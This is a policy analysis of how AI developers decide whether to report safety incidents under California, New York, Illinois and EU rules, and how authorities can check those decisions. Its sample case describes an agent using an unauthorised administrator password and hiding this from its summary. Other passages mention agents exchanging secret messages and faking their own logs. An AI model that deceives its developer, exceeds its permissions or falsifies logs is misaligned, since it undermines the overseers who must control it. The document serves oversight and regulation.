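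| Safeguards | The login alert reached staff after 19 hours. The monitor that scans agents' transcripts missed the session. |
| Instructions | Ordinary work, not a test. Nobody had told the agent that it could use other people's passwords. |
| Cyber test, 4 May | Broke into 12 of 40 simulated networks (30%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 47%). The company's danger threshold is 50%. |
| Conduct test, 6 May | Used a password it had found in 6 of 200 runs (3%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 6%). Disclosed this in all six. |
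| Limits of the tests | The cyber test supplied no passwords and used older agent software. Six disclosures cannot rule out concealment in up to 39% of such cases. |
| Dissent | Alignment researcher: "It hid the one fact we would have acted on. I would report." |
| Decision | No report. Head of safety, 11 June, 15:00. The product lead attended but had no vote, because the next release is due in July. |
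| Deadlines if this is wrong | New York and Illinois: 13 June, 16:00. EU Code, cybersecurity category: 15 June. California: 24 June, counting from the alert. |
| Reopen if | Another agent conceals its use of a password; a cyber test reaches 50%; the server proves to have a route to model weights; someone suffers an injury linked to the session. The head of security watches for these. Review on 10 September. |

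The 39% ceiling was calculated the same way as the earlier ceilings for clean test runs (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05). It is too high for the company to claim that its model used to be honest about passwords and has changed.

The legal assessment goes in a second table.

| Element | Evidence for | Evidence against | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights branch | Unauthorised access to a server | No weights on the server; no injury | Not met |
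| Mass harm or loss of control | Agent exceeded its permissions | No injury and no significant damage | Not met |
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | Agent's reasoning shows that it considered mentioning the password and left it out | Summary admits to an access problem | Probably met |
| Subverting controls or monitoring | Password got the agent past an access control | Agent left logs and alerts running | Arguable |
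| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | Ordinary work | None | Met |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Staff had not seen such concealment before; cyber test may understate skill | May assessment already assumed that the model would use found passwords | Not met, by a narrow margin |
| EU: a harm listed in Article 3(49) | Brief interruption of one internal service | Nobody hurt, no lasting damage | Not met |
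| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach | Administrator access without permission | One server; agent copied no data | Not met |

The decision depends almost entirely on the catastrophic-risk row. A hurried author might explain it like this:

> The agent accessed a build server during routine work and caused no harm. The model is below the company's cyber threshold. The event did not materially increase catastrophic risk, so it is not reportable.

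The first two sentences are true, but the paragraph is nearly useless because it would fit almost any event that hadn't yet hurt someone. It leaves out the password and the concealment. It relies on the absence of harm, although the deception branch doesn't require harm. "Below the threshold" also leaves out that the upper end of the range is 47% and that the test gave the model no passwords to use.

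An adequate version takes a little longer to write:

> The agent used an administrator's password that nobody had given it, and left this out of its summary. The company compared the risk with its May assessment, which already assumed that the model would sometimes use passwords it found. The concealment is new evidence and raises the estimated risk, because hidden access is harder to catch. The head of safety does not consider the increase material, because the agent did not alter the server logs, which revealed the access within a day. The company gave little weight to the cyber score, because that test supplied no passwords. It also assumed that this case is isolated. It found no other case in the past 30 days of logs, but it deletes older logs.

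This record lets an official see which parts of the reasoning to challenge, though it does not prove that the decision was right. An official in New York could reply that a reasonable person with these facts would believe the incident was reportable, and that a more capable model might tamper with the logs next time. The record also states the baseline for "increased" risk, which the acts do not specify, and discloses that the search for other cases was short.

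### Evidence to preserve

Even a well-written file is only the company's account. GovAI recommends that policymakers specify what data frontier developers must preserve, and observes that the limited investigations of recent incidents left important questions unanswered. Until lawmakers do so, each developer largely decides which data to keep.

A company has to start preserving evidence when someone notices the event. If the sample company waits until it has decided whether to report, routine deletion will have erased the session's original logs by 8 July. Someone should have the authority to suspend deletion immediately, without first arguing that the event is serious.

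| Material | What to keep | What a reviewer can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The whole session, with instructions, reasoning and every command | Whether the concealment looks deliberate |
| System logs | Logins, file access and network traffic | What the agent did, without relying on its own account |
| Model checkpoint | The exact weights in use, including any later fine-tuning | Whether the behaviour happens again |
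| Surrounding software | Tools, permissions, filters and monitor settings | Which safeguards failed |
| Evaluation settings | Tasks, prompts, scoring rule, number of attempts and raw results | Whether the scores support the decision |

The copied logs belong in storage that agents cannot alter. In the Hugging Face attack, agents reportedly faked parts of their own activity logs, so a developer that kept only the agents' version would have had a partly false record. GovAI also asks for more reliable attribution (telling which agent did what). This was hard in the sample case because the build server recorded the administrator's name, and investigators had to match the login times against the agent's transcript.

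A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at a particular moment. Companies may replace internal versions often, and without the checkpoint nobody can later test the model that misbehaved. With it, evaluators could recreate the situation 200 times and estimate how often the model hides the password. That estimate is more useful than a single exact repeat, which the checkpoint can't guarantee because the model's output is partly random and the servers around it change.

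New York's abandoned standard is a good working rule for recording evaluation settings. Under that standard, the company should keep enough detail for an outside tester to replicate the May cyber test.

### Privilege and the fear of a candid file

Company lawyers often want to run an investigation themselves so that legal privilege lets the company withhold its records from courts and authorities. This protection is narrower than many managers hope. In *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that privilege protects communications with a lawyer, not the underlying facts. In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach, although a law firm had helped to commission it. The court found that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons.

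EU law gives less protection to communications with in-house lawyers. The Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that in-house lawyers' communications with their employer are not privileged in the Commission's competition investigations. The court might apply the same rule to investigations under the AI Act, but that is untested.

The practical solution is to write two documents. The decision record contains the facts, the evidence on each element and the company's conclusion, and whoever writes it should assume that an outsider will read it. The lawyer's advice on how a court might rule goes in a separate memo. A company that marks everything as privileged can't easily prove its good faith with a file it refuses to disclose.

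Privilege aside, a candid file may hurt the company that wrote it. The researcher's dissent in the sample would help an attorney general show that the company had grounds for a reasonable belief. Managers who realize this may ask staff to discuss such matters by telephone rather than in writing.

That protects them less than it seems to. The transcript and the server logs contain the same damaging facts, and without a decision record an investigator would reconstruct the company's reasoning from stray chat messages. Employees can also raise objections elsewhere. Under SB 53, developers may not stop employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from taking certain serious concerns to the Attorney General. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern, and report quarterly to officers and directors. If the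 alignment researcher used that channel, the objection would reach the board whether or not the file mentioned it.

A misleading file may itself break the law. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes New York's earlier text as banning materially false statements in required documentation. The current California and New York acts ban such statements about catastrophic risk without specifying the audience. A court might decide that a private memo isn't a "statement", but a company that deliberately writes a false one risks the opposite ruling.

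Still, a company that is confident nobody will look at its file has little selfish reason to make it honest. One response is to offer legal protection for candour. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability safe harbours for developers that take part in a reporting scheme, and GovAI wants governments to pilot them for candid, early reports. The paper also suggests that developers in voluntary schemes pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.

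These proposals protect developers that report, so they may not cover the file on an event that a developer did not report. A legislature could extend the idea by waiving the fine for a mistaken decision if the developer had recorded it honestly within a week and reported once the mistake became clear. The file would also have to contain the evidence against the decision, because otherwise the weak paragraph above would get the same protection as the adequate one.

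A company that doesn't file a formal report can still brief the agency informally. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026), from an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that a developer may voluntarily brief an agency on a new capability or on early findings from tests of its own models. The sample company could tell DIGIT informally about the password. Its file should then record the date and what it disclosed, since people can easily misremember a vague conversation as a full disclosure. If the event turned out to qualify, the company would still have to file a report.

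### Storage costs and personal data

The cost of storage is a weak excuse for not keeping model checkpoints and transcripts. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Assuming storage costs $20 per terabyte per month, keeping one checkpoint for five years costs $2,400. Transcripts of 20,000 agent sessions a day, at 5 megabytes each, add up to 25 terabytes over 250 working days. Storing that year's worth costs $500 a month.

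Security is a better objection, because every extra copy of the weights could be stolen. The company can keep a single encrypted copy under the same protection as its current models. It should also keep the software needed to run the checkpoint, which may be harder to keep usable than the weights after several years of new hardware.

Transcripts can contain employees' names, customers' records and working passwords. The GDPR allows organisations to keep identifiable data only for as long as they need it, which is a reason not to store every session indefinitely just in case. A specific investigation is a much better justification for keeping the relevant session. The developer can replace names with codes, restrict access and set a deletion date. It should cancel exposed passwords before archiving anything.

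Redaction can destroy evidence, though. If an agent searched a colleague's mailbox for passwords, the messages it opened may show what it was looking for. The developer might then keep a sealed original for a few named investigators and give everyone else the redacted copy.

### Records written after the outcome is known

People remember their doubts differently once they know how things turned out. If the sample company writes its file in December, after six quiet months, the people writing it will probably remember the risk as obviously small, but if the same model has attacked a hospital by then, several will remember having been worried all along.

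The company needs to write the first version of the file within days and leave it unedited, adding later information as dated entries. To prove the date, it can compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and give it to its auditor. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but the auditor can use it later to confirm that the file has not changed. If the company started the file late, the first line should give the date and the reason, and the file should separate what staff knew at the time from what they have learned since.

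A company can write a defensive file on the first day as easily as in December, so a fixed date can't ensure that the file is sincere. The conditions for reopening constrain the company more, since later events can show whether it meant them. Suppose the head of security discovers a second concealed password at 10 a.m. on Monday 16 August. The company has already written that a second case would reopen the decision, so it would struggle to argue that this one adds no new information. If the two cases together support a reasonable belief, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 10 a.m. on Thursday 19 August.

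## How authorities and outsiders can check a decision not to report

The company in the sample case had written that it would reopen its decision if it found a second concealed password. If it found one and did not reopen the decision, no official would object, because none would know the file existed. An authority with strong powers to demand documents can make little use of those powers until something draws its attention to the company, unless it can request every closed file at once.

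### Who revealed the 2026 incidents

GovAI's list of how the public learned of the recent incidents includes no whistleblowers, auditors or mandatory reports. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its own systems, Anthropic announced its three breaches, and AISI published an account of its own hacking exercise. Reuters linked OpenAI to the takeover of the German wiki. According to Mission Local, Meta has also disclosed that its agents got into outside organisations' systems.

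All of these events reached other organizations' systems, which made them much easier to discover. The agent that used an administrator's password on its developer's own build server harmed no one outside the company and left nothing that a journalist could find.

One disclosure can lead to others, though. Matias and Zhang observe that after the Hugging Face attack, developers quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. It is encouraging that companies can find such incidents when they search their logs, but this also suggests that they had not been searching very hard before.

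### Employees and members of the public

When an event has no victim, the most likely source of information is an employee. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. The alignment researcher in the sample case could use the second ground, since failing to report a critical safety incident is a violation. She would be protected even if she was wrong about whether the incident met the reporting threshold, as long as her belief was reasonable.

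The engineer who noticed the strange login probably isn't a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law would still protect him if he reasonably believed the company had broken the law. An employee who thinks the event was dangerous but that the company could lawfully leave it unreported has a weaker claim to protection under both laws.

New York's RAISE Act contains no whistleblower clause, so employees depend on the state's general labour law, which covers suspected violations and substantial dangers to public health or safety. *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (Gurrieri, 2026) reports that the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, urged AI workers on 17 September 2026 to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* describes a confidential portal for these complaints.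 Illinois's whistleblower duties start on 1 January 2027, a year before its audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office has its own channel for tips.

All this helps more when more people know. Suppose five people know about the password and each has a 2% chance of telling an authority. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 9.6% (1 − 0.98^5). If 50 people know, the chance is 64%. A company that fears a leak therefore has a reason to keep its incident reviews small, which also makes them worse because fewer people can object.

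Members of the public can also report incidents, but the official channels suit them poorly. SB 53 requires Cal OES to provide a single reporting mechanism for developers and the public, according to the bill digest on CalMatters. Reporters must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, but an outsider who notices odd traffic from an AI company's servers can rarely know whether the model deceived its developer. In New York, DIGIT must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, according to the text from the New York State Legislature.

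Journalists can't easily find out what these channels have produced, because California's exemption from public records requests extends to covered employees' reports, according to the code section on Counsel Stack. The exemption makes it safer for an employee to come forward, but if the state doesn't act on a tip, the public is unlikely to learn that the tip existed.

### What the European Commission can demand

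The European Commission, acting through the AI Office, has the strongest powers of any authority discussed here, mainly under four articles of the AI Act.

- Article 91 lets it request the documentation that a provider of a general-purpose model must keep, and any further information it needs to assess compliance.
- Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or to the source code.
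- Article 93 lets the Commission request risk mitigation after an evaluation raises serious concern, and even ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that breaks its duties or obstructs any of these powers.

Under Article 91, the Commission could ask a provider to list every event since 2 August 2026 that staff examined as a possible serious incident and decided not to report, with the reasons. It doesn't have to know about a particular event first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose. The duty to track and report serious incidents would provide both, although a provider might argue that such a broad request goes beyond what is necessary.

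A provider that answers falsely commits a separate offence. The Commission can fine it under Article 101 for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, and does not have to prove that the hidden event was serious. This is important in doubtful cases, where the two sides would otherwise dispute the event's seriousness for years.

The power is weaker against a company that wrote nothing down. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has long held that a company must hand over existing documents but need not give answers that amount to admitting an infringement. If the Court took the same view of the AI Act, a company would have to hand over any candid record of its reasons, but if it had none, it could decline to answer some questions about them. A developer of an unreleased model could also dispute that Article 91 applies to it, on the ground that it isn't yet a provider.

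The Commission has been able to enforce these powers only since 2 August 2026, and there is no publicly known case in which it used them to obtain the record of a decision not to report. Its known dealings with OpenAI over the year's incidents involved notices OpenAI had sent. GovAI also points out that the EU regime does not require an independent external investigation after an incident, so even when an event is reported, the information about it may come only from the developer.

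### California's two offices

Cal OES reviews what developers send it, but SB 53 gives it no express power to inspect or demand their records. If a Cal OES official read about the password in a newspaper and asked for the decision record, the company could refuse. A false answer, however, could violate SB 53, which prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

State attorneys general can issue civil investigative demands, subpoena documents and compel testimony before they file a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is investigating the Hugging Face attack, could therefore probably obtain OpenAI's reasons for not reporting it, except for any privileged advice. To win a penalty under SB 53 for the failure to report, he would still have to show that the attack was a critical safety incident.

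An attorney general can also use other laws. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have filed or are considering actions over AI agents' intrusions into other parties' websites, generally under consumer protection law. A subpoena in such a case could reveal the company's record of its decision not to report, even if the event fell well below the reporting threshold. Companies can therefore face legal exposure over events they did not have to report.

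These checks depend on someone suspecting that an incident went unreported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in 2025 that California would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to enforce SB 53. The following August, Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the responsible committee, told the hearing on the Hugging Face attack that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Members of the public had little chance of finding out if she couldn't.

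Two other Californian bills concern who would do the checking. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. As drafted in 2025, neither bill would have given officials a company's file on an unreported event. A certifier might ask for such files before approving a developer, but certification under SB 813 was voluntary, so a company that wanted to hide an event could choose not to apply. Anyone relying on either bill should check its current text and status, since legislators can rewrite a bill almost completely between sessions.

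### New York's portal and enforcement unit

Large developers must register on DIGIT's November 2026 portal by 1 January, name three contacts for official inquiries and pay a share of DIGIT's costs. DIGIT can itself fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or to correct false information in it. But no clause in the RAISE Act lets DIGIT inspect records or issue subpoenas. DIGIT's parent department examines banks and insurers under other laws, and the RAISE Act does not expressly extend those powers to AI developers. DIGIT can therefore ask a company's contacts about an unreported incident, but the act does not oblige them to hand over records.

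A better option is for DIGIT to use its rulemaking power to require each large developer to submit a quarterly count of the suspected incidents it examined and closed, with the legal condition that each one failed to meet. An official who saw that a company had closed 60 cases of deception because the risk had not increased "materially" would know to ask about those cases first. The rule would need to define a suspected incident clearly, or companies would count very different things.

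New York supervises the summaries of risk from internal use a little more closely than California does, because DIGIT has to agree to any schedule other than a quarterly one. Current guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after each calendar quarter ends, according to the National Law Review.

The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. The Paypers reports that the centre will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks. It could test the claim that a released model is too weak to be dangerous, which would help check decisions not to report that relied on the developer's own scores. It would need the developer's cooperation to test an internal version with its filters removed.

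The Attorney General leads enforcement in New York as well. On 17 November, James announced a unit for AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET), which will enforce the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers six weeks before the act was due to take effect. James's office can subpoena a decision record, but one of its main investigative powers, in section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, covers repeated or persistent illegal conduct, so it fits a pattern of unreported incidents better than a single one.

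### Illinois's independent audits

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's requires an outside check on companies that does not depend on a tip. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent third party audit them every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates also wanted this rule in California and New York, but it did not make it into either law.

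The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and, if not, explain each deviation and recommend improvements, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Because the act requires incident reporting, the auditor has to judge whether the developer reported what it should have. The act also sets rules for access, according to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so the auditor should be able to see at least some files on unreported events.

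An auditor who finds one wrongly closed file among hundreds might still conclude that the company "substantially" complied. According to Skadden's description, the duty to explain deviations applies only if the company did not substantially comply, so the most useful finding for an official could stay in the auditor's working papers.

Law firms also disagree about who gets the audit report. Skadden says that within 30 days the developer must send it to the state agency and the Attorney General and publish a redacted copy with a summary. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that the developer must publish a high-level summary and give the authorities a copy on request. The enacted text should settle this. Even if Crowell & Moring is right, the authorities would know that an audit takes place every year and could request each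 report, which the developer must keep for the life of the model plus five years.

A random sample of closed files can easily miss the important ones, for example when a company closed 400 files in a year and only eight covered events it should have reported.

| Files the auditor reads | Chance of missing all eight |
|---|---|
| 40 | 43% |
| 120 | 6% |

The auditor would do better to skip the trivial files and read every file in which the decision depended on whether catastrophic risk had increased materially. But events for which nobody opened a file won't appear in any sample of files. To find them, the auditor has to start from the raw alerts and agent transcripts, pick some that look suspicious, and check whether each one led to an assessment.

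Few people know how to do this work, and many of them move between the companies, the authorities and the research groups. One example is the Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues, which calls for a stronger evaluation and assessment ecosystem in California. One of its writers now works at Cal OES and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. The report discloses these affiliations, and they don't make its advice wrong. But the Illinois rule that an auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other would not clearly exclude an auditor who hopes the developer will hire him later.

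The Illinois Attorney General alone enforces the act, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains. An audit that finds a missed report therefore leads to a penalty only if the Attorney General acts on the finding.

| Who wants the decision record | Can they compel the company to produce it? | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, under Article 91, if the developer is a provider | The Commission states a legal basis and purpose; it need not know of the event |
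| Cal OES | No express power in SB 53 | The company agrees |
| California Attorney General | Yes, probably by subpoena | A tip, a news story or another reason to investigate |
| DIGIT | No express power in the RAISE Act | The company agrees, or DIGIT adopts a reporting rule that covers it |
| New York Attorney General | Yes, probably by subpoena | A reason to investigate, as in California |
| Illinois auditor | Probably, under the act's access rules | The annual audit, from 2028 |
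| Illinois Attorney General | Probably by subpoena; the audit report without one | A reason to investigate, or an audit that finds a problem |

### What METR and Redwood agreed not to investigate

OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack. Without them, the public would know much less about the agents' secret messages and faked logs.

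However, the terms left out most of what an authority would need to judge OpenAI's decision. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been, how far its security had failed, how well it had investigated and fixed the problem, or whether it had acted properly on what it knew at the time.

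California's deadline runs from discovery, so whether OpenAI missed a deadline depends on what its staff knew in May, June and July. The investigators could describe the agents' conduct in detail but could not say when the company should have recognised it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised their report but noted that it hardly discussed OpenAI's organisational failures. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records, with little success.

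OpenAI had understandable reasons for some limits, since a full account of its security failures might help the next attacker and an open-ended investigation could take months. Neither reason explains why the investigators could not look at who knew what, and when. GovAI recommends that governments require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The company under investigation would then no longer choose the questions.

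Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised a more permanent arrangement. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*). Unlike any other voluntary check, this could let an outsider see an event that never becomes public. In the password case, an embedded evaluator might read the alert on the same morning as the engineer.

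An outside evaluator's ability to check decisions not to report depends on her contract. She would need access to the alerts, closed files and logs as well as the finished model, and permission to contact an authority without asking the company first. SB 53's protection for covered employees probably doesn't extend to an evaluator employed by another organisation. Under a confidentiality agreement like METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, she might know about an unreported incident and be unable to mention it. The company could also end the arrangement, for example after a disagreement.

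### What a penalty is worth

Suppose a large developer is considering not reporting an event that it knows is reportable in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes. If the authority has a 10% chance of finding out, about the chance that one of five employees speaks up in the earlier example, the expected penalty is at most $100,000.

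Suppose reporting would delay a product and cost the company $5 million. The table compares the penalties for an event that is still unreported 30 days after the deadline, assuming that daily fines, where the rule allows them, apply to all 30 days.

| Rule | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at 10% | Chance of detection at which silence stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | $100,000 | Silence pays even at 100% |
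| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | $300,000 | Silence pays even at 100% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), first violation | $30 million | $3 million | 17% |
| Moran's bill (proposed), up to $2 million a day | $60 million | $6 million | 8% |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (proposed), later violation | $90 million | $9 million | 6% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $60 million | 0.8% |

These are maximum penalties, and a court or regulator would often impose less. The authority also has to prove its case. If it had a one-in-three chance of persuading a court that the event met the threshold, the expected California penalty would fall to about $33,000, which might be less than the cost of legal advice on whether to report.

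A daily fine gives a company that has missed a reporting deadline a reason to hurry. Under a flat $1 million fine, it would gain nothing by reporting a week late instead of a year late. But a daily fine can also discourage a company from reporting at all. If new managers discover an unreported event after 200 days, reporting it could cost the company up to $200 million under the RAISE Act 2.0. If they stay silent and face a 10% chance of discovery on day 400, the expected penalty is up to $40 million. The turnover-based fine doesn't automatically grow each day, though a long delay would presumably make it larger.

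The second RAISE Act would also require annual outside safety audits and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings, according to PYMNTS. The audits would raise the chance of detection. The certification might matter as much as the fines, because an officer who signs a false filing takes on a personal risk that the company can't treat as a business expense.

The calculation leaves out other reasons for companies to be honest, such as concern about customers, employees and investigations under other laws. OpenAI, for example, notified the EU of an event that it may not have been obliged to report. Companies may therefore report some events even when the fine is small, but the fines in force in California add very little to these other reasons. Raising the fines would help less than raising the chance that events inside the company are detected. That chance could be close to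 zero if only two or three people know about an event.

### Protection for companies that report

The other way to encourage reporting is to reduce its burden and legal risk. The safe harbours that *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* and GovAI propose would address developers' reluctance to disclose anything that increases their legal exposure. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. They propose better infrastructure to make reporting less burdensome, and strong standards on conflicts of interest. Neither measure requires an authority to give up any power.

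Moran's bill goes much further. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, nobody could use a report, or material created solely to prepare one, as evidence against the developer in any civil, criminal or administrative proceeding. Governments could not use the submitted information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. There are three exceptions:

- agencies may use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety;
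- the Secretary of Commerce may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself;
- anyone may still hold the developer liable on the basis of information obtained independently of the report.

The last exception helps a victim like Hugging Face, which had its own logs and could sue without seeing OpenAI's report. It helps much less when the incident stayed inside the company. If a developer reports that its agents have been falsifying safety logs for months, there may be no independent information. If an attorney general later subpoenaed the original logs, the developer would probably argue that he knew to ask for them only because of the report. The developer's protection is therefore strongest for the incidents that outsiders are least able to discover, which encourages reporting but makes it harder to hold anyone responsible.

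The bill offers no comparable protection for a decision not to report. A file explaining why a company didn't report isn't material created solely to prepare a report, so it could still be used as evidence. The Secretary could also inspect a developer's records, issue subpoenas to check compliance, and demand any omitted records. A company unsure whether it must report an incident would therefore take less legal risk by reporting it. Combining a safe harbour with these powers makes more sense than a safe harbour alone, because a company that doesn't expect to be checked has no need for the protection that reporting brings.

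The ban on using reports "to regulate" is harder to defend. Ziosi and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If a report showed that a developer's monitoring didn't work, Moran's bill would let the government respond to the immediate danger but might prevent it from using that report to justify a lasting rule for the same developer. Lawmakers could allow that use and still keep the report out of private lawsuits.

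American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which is not their regulator. A pilot who does so within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for an inadvertent violation, but not for a deliberate one, a crime or an accident. Wei and Heim treat the choice between sending reports to a regulator and sending them to a non-regulatory agency as one of the main questions in designing a reporting system for AI. No frontier AI law has yet tried sending them to a non-regulatory agency.

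An AI version could waive the fine for late reporting when a company corrects an honest mistake before anyone else exposes it. The company would still be liable for any harm the model caused. The managers who discovered the old event on day 200 would then no longer have a $200 million incentive to conceal it. The authority would need the original decision record to judge whether the mistake was honest, so a company that had kept no record would find the waiver hard to get.
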